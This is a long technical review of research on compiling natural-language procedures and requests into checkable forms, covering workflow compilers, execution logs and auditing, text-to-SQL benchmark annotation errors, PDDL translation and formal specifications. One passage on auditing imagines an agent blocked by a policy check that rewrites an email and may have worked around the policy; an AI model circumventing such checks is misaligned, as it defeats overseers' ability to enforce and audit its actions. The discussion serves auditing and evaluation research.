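*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARTIC, which compiles long written procedures of the kind companies give their staff. ARTIC divides a procedure into steps and declares which "artifacts", or named intermediate results, each step reads and writes. A model still carries out many steps from instructions in ordinary language, but it receives only the declared inputs, and software determines which step comes next.

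One of the procedures assigns patients to a care programme. Patients qualify for complex care if they have a high risk score *or* have recently needed urgent treatment. An agent working from the full text can misread "or" as "and". It can also rely on the doctor's request instead of the treatment history. ARTIC gives the complex-care decision its own step, which receives only the risk score and the treatment history. To find steps that need splitting, it estimates how many branches each step contains and how much text a model would have to keep track of.

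Because a model does the translation, ARTIC also checks the result against the original procedure. Ordinary software first confirms that every artifact a step reads will exist on every path to that step. For example, if an early step retrieves medical records only for high-risk patients, a later step cannot rely on having records for all patients.

A model then checks fidelity piece by piece. If ARTIC splits the payments request into finding customers and emailing them, the model has three smaller questions to answer:

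- Is the list of customers all that the emailing step needs?
- Does the finding step select the customers that the request describes?
- Does the emailing step do what the request asks with them?

Xu, Guo and colleagues call such questions local obligations, and they show that if every obligation holds, the compiled version is faithful, meaning that it can produce only results the original text allows. It need not produce all of them, since a vague procedure may allow several.

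ARTIC uses dry runs to check a compiled procedure against its original text. It lists the conditions in the procedure and invents cases in which changing one condition changes the outcome. A model then simulates the original text and the compiled version separately, and ARTIC looks for disagreements. In one example, the compiled version checked that a referral existed but not that it came from someone entitled to make one. An invented case with a referral from an unqualified person exposed the error.

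A dry run of the payments request would have a good chance of catching the problem with Dina, since a model reading the original sentence might well include her. It would be less likely to help Ali, because if the model takes "late" to refer to the arrival date in both simulations, the results will agree whatever the user meant. The proof about local obligations has the same limit, because it defines what the original text allows by how a model simulates it.

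The evaluation covered 488 cases from 11 workflows, with three models carrying out the steps. These are the average percentages of cases solved:

| Model carrying out the steps | Original text | Python written by a coding agent | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 72 | 85 |

ARTIC's headline gain is 28 points over the original text, but its lead over generated code is about 11 points. Much of that lead comes from the patient-care workflow, where the code solved at most 12% of cases. Without that workflow, the lead with GLM-4.7-Flash falls from 12 points to six. ARTIC also made results more repeatable. In ten runs of each patient-care case, it got about 72% of the cases right every time, compared with 16% for the original text.

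The evidence for the fidelity checks is weaker. Removing the dry runs and the local obligations lowered the success rate from 88% to 72%, but this test used one model and one workflow with 25 cases, so the difference is four patients. Some of the drop could come from ordinary variation between compilations, since three compiler models produced versions of the same workflow that scored 76%, 80% and 84% in a separate comparison. Splitting up difficult steps seems to matter more, since the success rate was 48% with neither the splitting nor the dry runs.

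### Which errors each design can catch

| Design | Catches before running | Leaves to run time | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCompiler | Unknown operations, mismatched types, missing parameters | Misspelled columns, invalid filters and queries | A valid filter on the wrong date |
| Compiled AI | Broken code, some security flaws, wrong answers on known examples | Answers from a model that have the wrong format or fall outside a set range | A mistake in the specification, or a plausible but wrong answer from a model |
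| ARTIC | Results that a step needs but may not have, disagreements between dry runs | Step outputs that break a declared constraint | A misreading that both dry runs share, or poor judgement within a step |

In *COVENANT*, Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026) use a model to help turn written instructions into a tree of steps, and software then turns the tree into a graph that a controller follows. They proved that the graph has exactly the same paths as the tree, but the proof does not cover whether the tree matches the instructions. An automatic audit accepted all 120 of their graphs and rejected 600 that they had deliberately corrupted.

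COVENANT raised the overall success rate from 43% to 73% across 25 combinations of agent and model. But one airline task required the agent to cancel every booking that met certain conditions, and the workflow could not represent the repetition. Agents often cancelled one booking and stopped. Results on that task got worse in 24 of the 25 combinations.

In *Purpose IR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also prove a guarantee about compiled programs, which their system uses to limit what an agent may keep after reading private data. For the request "Send the meeting link and meeting time to my assistant", the program releases only the link and the time, even if the agent has read the whole invitation. The guarantee is that if two invitations give the program the same link and time, the agent's stored facts will be identical, however much the rest differs. They state that this holds relative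 to the compiled program, which may not capture what the user intended.

Checks that look at the data can catch errors that checks on the plan alone miss. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that records what an agent has seen in each file and uses those records to test the agent's next operation. If an agent filters for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", an ordinary database returns no rows. If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, it rejects the filter and shows the agent the real values.

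Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with an existing agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, using the same language model for both. Silent errors (wrong answers that look normal) fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Taking "November payment" to mean the wrong set of payments is an error in choosing data, and it cannot be detected from the data because both sets of payments exist.

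### What an execution log proves

Suppose Ali complains that he paid on time. The log shows that plan 7f3a ran and that the mail server accepted a message to him. With the plan and the payments file, an auditor can rerun the filter and see that it selected Ali because his money arrived two days after the due date. This confirms that the system followed the representation, but even a more detailed execution record would not show whether the user meant the arrival date.

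Even the narrower conclusion requires a good log. The log above does not record which version of `payments.csv` the program read, so if somebody has corrected a date since then, the auditor may get a different result. Similarly, the log entry in Compiled AI's drug-approval example contains the decision and the version of the rules, but not the facts the model extracted from the patient's notes. Unless another part of the system keeps those facts, an auditor cannot tell whether the rules or the extraction caused a wrong refusal.

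*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor needs to reach a verdict: the action, the circumstances, enough information to apply the relevant rule, the chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if a company requires approval before any mass email but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the system complied.

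The circumstances of an action matter because the same final action can have different histories. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who saw only the final email in the log could not tell whether the agent had followed the policy or worked around it.

Tampering is the easier problem. A system can store a hash with each entry, a short code computed from that entry and the one before, so that if someone later edits an entry, the hashes no longer match. It can also sign entries so that outsiders can verify them. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

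A signature shows that nobody has altered a record, but the record may have been false from the start. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, also point out that every record can be authentic while the account as a whole is incomplete. An auditor therefore needs a list, fixed in advance, of the records that each kind of run should produce. In the payments log, "accepted by mail server" does not mean that Ali received the email. A missing delivery report indicates a gap only if the rules require one, for instance within an hour. Even then, the auditor has to rule out that the report exists and the search missed it.

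Dina's case is harder to notice because she got no email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from execution graphs, which record what depended on what. A graph could link Ali's email to his row in the file and to the filter condition, but for Dina there is no email to trace back from. The log would have to list the rows that the filter dropped, and somebody would have to read the list.

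Logs can still help people judge fidelity if they cover more than the execution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording how an agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. For the payments request, the log might include a rejected plan to use the payment date. The user could then say whether rejecting it was right.

### Why leave some steps in natural language?

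Comparing two dates is easy to formalize, but a formal rule may do badly at deciding whether a customer had a good excuse for paying late. *Compiled AI* measured this kind of difference on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poorly scanned text. A program that used only fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A program that ran a fixed sequence of steps but called a model to read each field got 80.0%, the same as giving the whole job to a model. This second program also did better than the model alone on the individual lines of each invoice, 80.4% to 74.5%.

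In that hybrid design, the program determines when to call the model, what to ask and what form the answer must take. This keeps the order of steps predictable, but the model's answers can still vary or be wrong. Software can check that an invoice total is a number, but not that the model copied it from the right line.

Some procedures explicitly require judgement. In one workflow that Xu, Guo and colleagues tested, staff must use their experience to decide whether a mismatch between a business's name and its email address is a typing error or a sign of a made-up company. ARTIC can give the model the right information, but the decision still depends on how well the model judges. ARTIC solved 62% to 64% of these cases, slightly fewer than the generated code did.

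Formalizing a judgement can also make it worse. Xu, Guo and colleagues found that the coding agent often replaced judgement with simple rules such as keyword matching. These worked well in some simpler workflows but may not work in harder ones. In the payments example, "had a good excuse" might become a search for the words "bank holiday". That rule would be repeatable and easy to audit, but it would miss a customer who had been in hospital. In a warehouse-inspection workflow, one model solved 80% of cases when working from the original text but only 50% when working from ARTIC's compiled version.

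A reasonable compromise is to formalize what a step may read and return, and leave the judgement in ordinary language. A step that judges a customer's excuse could read only the customer's recent messages and return "excused", "not excused" or "unclear", and the sentence it relied on. The program could send the unclear cases to a person. An auditor might not get the same answer by running the step again, but could read the sentence and decide whether it was a good excuse.

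## How can a representation pass every automatic check and still be wrong?

The payments plan passed its checks, ran without error and sent a reminder to a customer who had paid early. Database queries often fail without an error too. A misspelled column name produces an error message, but if the model chooses the wrong column, the database returns rows that look just as plausible as the right ones. Researchers can study these mistakes closely because they have collected thousands of questions with queries that people wrote to answer them, although many of those queries are also wrong.

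### Four ways to get a query wrong

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, two benchmarks for systems that translate questions into SQL, the usual language for database queries. Each example has a question, a database and a reference query written by a human annotator, and some also have a note with background knowledge. Jin and colleagues sorted the annotation errors into four patterns. The percentages are shares of the faulty examples and add up to more than 100 because one example can have several errors.

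| Pattern | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query against question | The question excludes the two end values of a range, but the query includes them | 29% | 49% |
| Query against data | An event has several budget rows, but the query does not add them up | 58% | 58% |
| Query against domain knowledge | The query subtracts birth year from current year to get a patient's age | 11% | 12% |
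| Ambiguous question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 30% | 24% |

Conflicts between the query and the data are the most common of these errors, and nobody can find them by reading only the question and the query. For example, one table in a database of Californian schools lists both schools and school districts, and its `rtype` column identifies which each row is. The documentation labelled that column "unuseful", so annotators left it out of their queries, and some queries about schools could return districts.

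One Spider question asks for a weather summary within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains this:

```sql
ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)
```

In Snowflake, the database system that this benchmark uses, `ST_POINT` takes the longitude first, so the query looks for weather in north-western Ukraine. A structural check can confirm only that the function receives two numbers. A range check would not help either, because 51.5 is within the valid latitude range of −90 to 90. The same swap for Tokyo would produce an impossible latitude of about 140, so whether a range check catches the mistake depends on the location.

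One question in BIRD asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotator wrote that this means K-12, and the query picks the school with the highest K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. If one school had 300 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 10 in kindergarten, and another had 290 and 40, the query would return the second school, with 330 pupils, even though the first has more in the grades the user asked about.

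Anyone who reads Snowflake's manual can find the swapped coordinates. The K-12 mistake is harder to catch because the query follows the note exactly. A system that relies on the note will make the same mistake and be marked correct.

### How many of the reference answers are wrong?

Jin and colleagues first used an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each example, the reviewer wrote small test queries, ran them on the database and produced a report. Two researchers independently checked every example it flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then searched the same databases for similar mistakes and, for BIRD, added errors that a team at Arcwise had already found. In total, 263 of the 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev were faulty (52.8%), as were 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with published answers (62.8%).

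These rates depend on how strict the auditors are. Seven of the faulty Spider examples require the system to remove quotation marks from its output, although the questions don't include this requirement. This is a fault in a benchmark because a good answer fails, but many users wouldn't care about the quotation marks.

Other audits of BIRD have produced lower figures. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random examples from its development set, which researchers use for their own testing, and found 34% faulty. Jin and colleagues had to correct 48 of 100 random examples from the same set. Chance could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 examples, about 27% of the set. Judging whether an example is faulty is hard even within one team. The two reviewers who labelled examples for Zhou and colleagues agreed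 on 86% of them, and two professors settled the rest.

BIRD's creators reviewed the set and published a new version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample remained. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the new version is faulty, compared with 39% of the old one.

### What a score against human answers measures

To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on their 100 random examples before and after correcting the errors. CHESS's score went from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, and GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score improved slightly. The similarity between the original and corrected rankings was so small that it could easily be chance.

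It is clearer that these changes exist than how large they are. With 100 examples, one question changes a score by a point, so agents with similar scores can easily swap ranks. The researchers also rewrote some questions to make them clearer and revised examples for up to three rounds to reach agreement with their AI reviewer. This may have favoured agents that interpret questions the way o3 does.

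In 12 examples, the agent CHESS was marked wrong, then right after researchers changed only the reference query. In 11 of those, the query CHESS wrote in the original test already matched the corrected answer. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten to count each item only once. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit in two examples after the corrections because it had made the same mistake as the annotators.

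The effect on any benchmark score is easy to work out. Let e be the share of reference answers that are faulty, a the share of sound answers that a system matches, and m the share of faulty answers that it matches. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If 37% of the annotators' answers are faulty, a system that is always right and never matches a faulty answer scores 63%. To score 80%, a system has to match at least 46% of the faulty answers, even if it gets every sound example right. Some of those matches may be harmless, for example when a question is ambiguous and the annotator chose a sensible reading. But a system can also raise its score by learning the annotators' habits, including bad ones.

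Scoring a system against human answers measures its agreement with the annotators, which only partly reflects its fidelity to what users mean. Sosso and colleagues found errors in about half of the reference specifications in CLEVER, so faulty reference answers are not limited to databases. Large differences between systems may still be meaningful, but small ones are much less informative. Zhou and colleagues calculate, on deliberately cautious assumptions, that BIRD's development set cannot reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

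### The right answer from the wrong query

Benchmarks usually compare the results of two queries, because many queries can mean the same thing. But queries with different meanings can also return the same rows.

One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them alphabetically. This works while every lap takes less than ten minutes, but an 11-minute lap would sort below a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2". Jin and colleagues added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap so that the faulty query would give a different answer from a correct one. They had to alter the data this way for six of their 100 examples.

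*SpotIt* (2025) converts two queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for a small database on which their results differ. It found generated queries whose results matched those of the human-written query on BIRD's own database but not on another one. This makes the comparison stricter, but it does not show which query is right.

Neither method helps with a new request. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that when a real user asks a question, there is no reference query to compare with.

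### Can an AI reviewer find the errors?

A reviewer that does not need a reference answer would be more useful. People confirmed 228 of the 274 errors (83%) that the AI reviewer reported in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of the 79 (89%) that it reported in Spider 2.0-Snow. It also found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had reported. But Jin and colleagues did not check every example that the reviewer passed, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

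Zhou and colleagues tested the same reviewer on 298 hand-labelled BIRD examples. It found 83% of the faulty examples and wrongly flagged 19% of the sound ones. Their own system, SALUS, found 93% and wrongly flagged 11%. In SALUS, four models from three companies each write a query. The system then compares their queries and results with the reference and estimates which model to trust for each kind of query.

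SALUS did worst where nothing would lead the models to disagree with the reference. For example, one question is how many posts people created on a certain day, and two tables in the database give different counts. If all four models and the annotator use the same table, nothing looks wrong. SALUS caught only four of seven such inconsistencies, while the reviewer that explored the data caught five. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods, but looking at the data may reveal problems that having more models judge the query would not.

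A simple checklist may also help. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) has experts check whether each query returns exactly the required columns, uses the right tables, and handles ties, duplicates and missing values correctly. In the payments example, a reviewer checking for missing values would have found Dina, whose empty arrival date kept her off the mailing list. The reviewer would then have had to ask the user whether unpaid bills count as late, because neither the data nor the request specifies this.

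### Planning problems that solve the wrong problem

Planning has a stricter automatic check than databases do. Software called a planner searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, both described in a planning problem that is often written in a language called PDDL. If no actions can reach the goal, the planner finds no plan.

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, descriptions of planning problems in ordinary language and asked it to translate them into PDDL. Software could read 96.1% of the results and find a plan for 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

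One description has three blocks, with b2 on b3 and b1 alone. The robot must turn each stack upside down, so the correct goal has b3 on b2. If a model wrote b2 on b3 instead, the planner would solve the problem by doing nothing, because b2 is already on b3.

Zuo and colleagues recognise correct answers in different wordings by turning each problem into a graph of objects and facts. They add any facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, then look for a one-to-one match with the reference's graph. They proved that this method accepts a problem exactly when it is equivalent to the reference. The references are probably also more reliable than BIRD's, because software generated each problem and its description together from templates.

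Models also failed without misreading the request. They often added object types that the supplied planning domain did not have, apparently because they remembered other versions of it. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

Saraiva and Kirste report a very different result in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a paper for a 2026 planning workshop. In their system, the model builds the problem by calling planning software to declare objects, starting facts and goals. The software keeps the current version of the problem and rejects any change that breaks its rules. On 2,550 problems, Qwen 3.5 made only six inexact formalizations and GPT-OSS made 15. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% in every domain.

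It would be easy to credit the step-by-step method with the whole improvement since Planetarium, but the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Planetarium | Saraiva and Kirste |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and others from 2024 | Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS |
| Descriptions | Many summarise, as in "invert each stack" | Templates that spell out the start and the goal |
| Domains | Blocks, grippers, floor tiles | Blocks, logistics, rovers |
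| Method | Write the whole problem at once | Build it through checked calls |

Saraiva and Kirste also had the same models write whole PDDL files for the same problems. The error rates were 7.1% for Qwen and 5.5% for GPT-OSS, compared with 0.2% and 0.6% for the new method. The new method removed about nine-tenths of the errors or more, but the whole files were already correct about 93% of the time or more. Most of the improvement over the earlier study's 24.8% must come from the newer models, the more explicit descriptions or the choice of domains, and neither study separates their effects.

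Even the smaller gain may not come from working in steps. GPT-OSS often declared a complete problem in one call, and runs that did this were still 99.5% accurate. The structured format and the software's feedback probably matter more. The software rejected 1,612 calls, 43% of which would have made the problem differ from the correct one. Structural checks can therefore catch some errors of meaning, but only when the error also breaks a rule. For example, they would catch a call that names a nonexistent block but might miss one that swaps two existing blocks.

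A valid plan also did not prove that the problem was faithful. Four of Qwen's six inexact problems and three of GPT-OSS's 15 still led to plans that worked for the original task. The models were given complete descriptions, which they only had to transcribe. Saraiva and Kirste say their method still needs testing on real users' language, with its ambiguities and omissions.

### What richer types can catch

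An ordinary program will add a number of apples to a number of dollars, because both are numbers. *Semantic Contracts as the Missing Middle Layer for Reliable AI Mathematics* (2026) introduces SC-IR, a language that gives each quantity a more specific type, such as `Count[apple]` or `Rate[km,litre]`. Six typing rules determine which combinations make sense, and software applies them before calculating anything. If a solution fails, the model receives a label showing whether the fault was in the translation, the types or the later verification.

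The evaluation used the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set. SC-IR caught 21 unit errors that ordinary code had executed without any warning. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the solutions, SC-IR accepted 61.8% of them, and 96.8% of those were correct. Plain Python from the same model solved 95.0% of all the problems. Refusing more than a third of the problems is a lot to give up for less than two percentage points of accuracy. The accepted problems may also have been easier than average, in which case the types contributed even less. The types are easier to justify with a weaker model, or where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

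Type checks also depend on the labels the model assigns. In an example from *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model's program labels the 60 as a count instead of an amount of money. The calculation 500 − 60 = 440 is correct, but the checker rejects it for subtracting a count from dollars. If the model had labelled everything correctly but added the 60, the checker would have accepted the wrong answer of $560, because both amounts are in dollars.

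If latitude and longitude had different types, `ST_POINT` could have rejected the swapped coordinates. Types could also distinguish "pupils in grades 1 to 12" from "pupils in K-12", but whoever wrote the note in BIRD believed these were the same and would presumably have given them one type.

Types cannot settle what "late" means in the payments example. A designer could give the date of payment and the date of arrival separate types, but "late" could sensibly refer to either, so both readings would pass a type check. Types can only exclude combinations that make no sense to anybody.

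### Checking promises one by one

Some requests include requirements that a type cannot express but a program can test. Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, studied short music programs. A user might ask for 120 beats per minute, a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle and a bass line within a certain range. In one example, the program delays every kick by an eighth of a cycle. It still compiles and plays, even though the kicks no longer fall on the quarters.

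Four models wrote 4,000 programs in total. About 81% compiled, but only 16% were shown to satisfy every constraint. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because Ding's checker could not fully trace every program that compiled, and an untraced program may have satisfied them all. Of the programs it could trace, about three-quarters violated at least one constraint. The rate was 99.9% for requests from musicians and other experts, partly because the test required exact track names, and 59% for simpler, controlled requests. The lower rate is probably a better guide to how often a program that runs does something the user explicitly ruled out.

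The checker needs the promises stated in a formal contract, which someone also has to write. When Ding had a model translate 600 requests into contracts, 96% were valid and executable, but only 8% were equivalent to the correct contract.

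## How well do generated program specifications capture what was asked?

Ding could grade the generated contracts because each request came with a correct contract. Most requests for software have no correct specification to compare with, but programmers often have tests, which can also check a specification.

### Scoring a specification with tests

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses tests to measure the soundness and completeness of specifications in Dafny. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts the correct output for every test. Its completeness score is the share of corrupted outputs it rejects. Software produces these by altering the correct outputs, for instance by dropping an item from a list or adding a random amount to a number.

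His main example asks for the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4's two postconditions amount to the following:

```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in output ==> n in a[..] && n in b[..]
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |output| ==> output[p] != output[q]
```

`n in a[..]` means n is in array a, and `==>` means "implies". The first line requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats.

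For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5], which satisfies both lines. But [4] alone and [5] alone also satisfy them, because neither line requires the result to contain *all* the shared elements. The empty list passes too, since it has no elements to break a rule. The specification scored 0.6 for completeness. Replacing `==>` in the upper line with `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes the problem by requiring every shared element to be in the result.

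Both scores are easy to work out by hand. This is a small invented test set for the same task:

| Arrays | Right output | Corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [2,3] | [2], [3], [2,3,9], [2,3,3] |
| [5,6] and [6,7] | [6] | [], [7], [6,6], [5,6] |

Six possible specifications would score as follows:

| Specification | Sound? | Corrupted outputs rejected | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
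| `true` (accepts anything) | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| `==>`, no repeats | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| `<==>`, repeats allowed | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| `<==>`, no repeats | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| `<==>`, no repeats, ascending order | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| `<==>`, but with "in either array" for "in both" | No | Not scored | – |

The specification that requires ascending order gets a perfect score, although it would reject [3,2], which most people would accept as a list of the shared elements. The scores don't show this problem because every right output in the tests is in ascending order. Adding [3,2] to the right outputs would expose it, but adding [3,2] to the corrupted outputs would lower the better specification's score for accepting a good answer. Somebody therefore has to decide which outputs are right. Systems such as TiCoder ask the user, while a benchmark relies on whoever wrote its tests.

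Ordinary software often can't run a specification that contains "for all", so Lahiri's tool uses Dafny's verifier to check it against a test. The tool deletes the function's body, fixes the inputs at the test's values and sets the result to the correct output. The verifier then tries to prove that the postconditions hold. If it succeeds, the tool swaps in a corrupted output, and the proof should then fail.

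A failed proof doesn't strictly show that the output breaks the specification, because the verifier may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri thinks this is unlikely, since the verifier has just proved the same statement for the right output and only one value has changed. But verifiers do fail on some correct specifications. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to check every number up to 96 as a possible divisor, and it may not do so without help. Because of such failures and practical problems such as trouble reading the files, the tool covered only 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications.

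### What human reviewers missed

The dataset's creators had already labelled each specification as wrong, weak or strong, and Lahiri's scores mostly agreed with those labels. With a few exceptions, strong specifications scored above 0.66 and weak ones below. One of the wrong specifications came from the misreading of "duplicates" described at the start, in which GPT-4 kept one copy of each number.

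At least three of the "strong" specifications were too weak. One was the specification for shared elements. Another, for removing the elements of one array from a second array, had the same one-way implication, so a program could remove other elements too. The third, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference be larger than the result. For [1,4,9], it would accept 1,000 as well as the right answer, 8. A reviewer could easily miss this because the condition is true of the right answer.

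Another three specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because of errors in the tests. The dataset's builders had copied some values wrongly, such as 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. A failed soundness check shows that a test and a specification disagree, but someone still has to find out which is wrong.

Newer models write Dafny specifications much more reliably. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 108 of 110 Dafny programs, in two attempts on average. They had to write both the specifications and the hints the verifier needs to complete its proofs. Some postconditions were too weak even though the code verified, and the tests exposed every defect.

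Tests can do this because Dafny relies only on a method's postcondition when it checks a call to that method. If the postcondition is too weak, the verifier cannot prove that the call returns the expected output. But the proof also fails if the postcondition correctly allows more than one output. A test that demands exactly [4,5] would fail with the repaired specification for shared elements, which also allows [5,4]. Lahiri considered scoring specifications this way and decided it was too strict, partly for this reason. The tester can avoid the problem by ignoring order when comparing the lists, but has to know that order doesn't matter.

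### Building a specification in pieces

Some specifications are too complicated for a model to write reliably in one go. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) illustrates this with a programming puzzle. A depot is a grid with walls in some cells, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must determine whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it.

NL2Postcond, a method from 2024, prompts a model to write the whole postcondition at once. With one prompt, the model produced a long formula that mixed up rows and columns. With a simpler prompt, it produced a postcondition that required only that the bomb be inside the grid whenever the program answers "possible", so a program that always answered "impossible" would satisfy it.

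Expecto works from the top down. The model begins with an outline:

- If the answer is "possible", the bomb's position is valid and a bomb there destroys every wall.
- If the answer is "impossible", no valid position would destroy every wall.

At this stage, "valid position" and "destroys every wall" are described only in English. The model then formalizes each one separately, adding further definitions as needed.

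After each step, Expecto checks the new definition's syntax and types, and uses a solver to test it against any examples that came with the request. The solver can do this before the specification is complete by letting the unfinished parts mean anything. If no meaning for those parts would make the specification agree with an example, the finished part must be wrong.

Suppose the model numbers the rows and columns from 0, as programmers often do. The request includes an example with a single cell containing a wall, where the right answer is to put the bomb in row 1, column 1. The model's definition would allow only row 0, column 0, so the example fails whatever "destroys every wall" turns out to mean. Expecto then sends the definition back to the model with an error message.

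This example would not catch a definition that mixed up rows and columns, because a one-cell grid has one row and one column. Building a specification in pieces makes errors easier to locate, but the examples still have to expose them.

On two collections of programming problems, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as its baselines. Lee and Heo also tried it on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. This is a harder and more useful test because the specification has to catch a mistake a programmer actually made. There, Expecto produced 3 to 7 times as many correct specifications that detected a bug. But early systems like NL2Postcond caught only a small share of such bugs, so even a several-fold improvement may leave many undetected.

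### When the model does better than its score

For short functions, newer models now write specifications so well that a benchmark's own faults can hide it. CLEVER accepts a specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, and half of those references turned out to be faulty. When its creators first tested it, no system got more than three of the 161 specifications accepted. Sosso and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to three runs at each problem, with different prompts:

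| | All 161 problems | The 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote an arguably valid specification | 159 (98.8%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| CLEVER accepted a specification | 67 (41.6%) | 65 (81.3%) |

Even among the 80 problems with a sound reference, CLEVER did not accept 13 valid specifications. In all 13 cases, Claude and the person who wrote the reference had interpreted the English differently, and both interpretations were defensible.

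CLEVER can also accept specifications that it should reject. Two of the 67 accepted specifications counted as equivalent to the reference only because no program could satisfy either one.

The models made different kinds of mistakes from the people who wrote the references. In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the writer mistranslated the idea into Lean, most often by writing "and" where "if" was needed. For example, when the rule "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" is written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, which no program can guarantee. Claude rarely made this kind of mistake, but it sometimes left out a condition altogether.

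The readings differed most often on unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number in a function meant for positive ones. Models seem to differ in how strictly they treat such inputs. In the 22 cases where Claude's first specification was a defensible alternative to the reference, it was stricter in 15 and looser in one. GPT-5.4's alternatives were more often looser. If a user doesn't say how to handle an unusual input, the result may therefore depend on which model writes the specification.

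Even with examples and test cases, the models still made different choices from the reference writer. With this help and some general advice, Claude produced ten more valid specifications in a single run, but CLEVER accepted three fewer.

Sosso and colleagues also asked the models to write programs and prove them correct against the references. This exposed only about half of the faulty references. Claude produced a program and a valid proof for 34 of the others, so a completed proof does not show that the specification is sound. This happened most often where the fault had made the specification too weak.

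The 98.8% figure should be read with some caution because the models judged which specifications were valid. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but nobody outside the team confirmed that each of Claude's specifications was good.

The tasks were also short, self-contained functions with a written description. On issues from real software projects, only 56% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote passed Ma and colleagues' audit. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the auditors and methods differed. Still, the newer model did much worse on the harder material, which suggests that success on small functions does not carry over to large projects, where requests leave out much of the intended behaviour.

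### Requiring exactly one answer

Many of the faults above are forms of looseness, where a specification accepts outputs that nobody wanted. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a programming language that rules this out. Programmers write only specifications, and a language model writes the program. The model must also prove that the specification allows a single output for each valid input:

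if the specification accepts both o₁ and o₂ for the input x, then o₁ = o₂

A separate proof must show that at least one output exists, which rules out specifications that contradict themselves. Dafny's verifier checks both proofs. With the names changed, their specification for the largest number in a list is:

```
func largest(numbers: seq<int>) -> m: int
requires |numbers| >= 1:
    for n in numbers:
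        n <= m
    m in numbers
```

A short proof shows that the specification allows only one answer. If two numbers satisfied it, both would be in the list and neither could be larger than the other, so they would be equal. Without the line `m in numbers`, the proof fails, because 9 and 1,000 would both be acceptable answers for [1,4,9]. Requiring such a proof would also have caught the weak specification in Lahiri's dataset for finding the largest difference.

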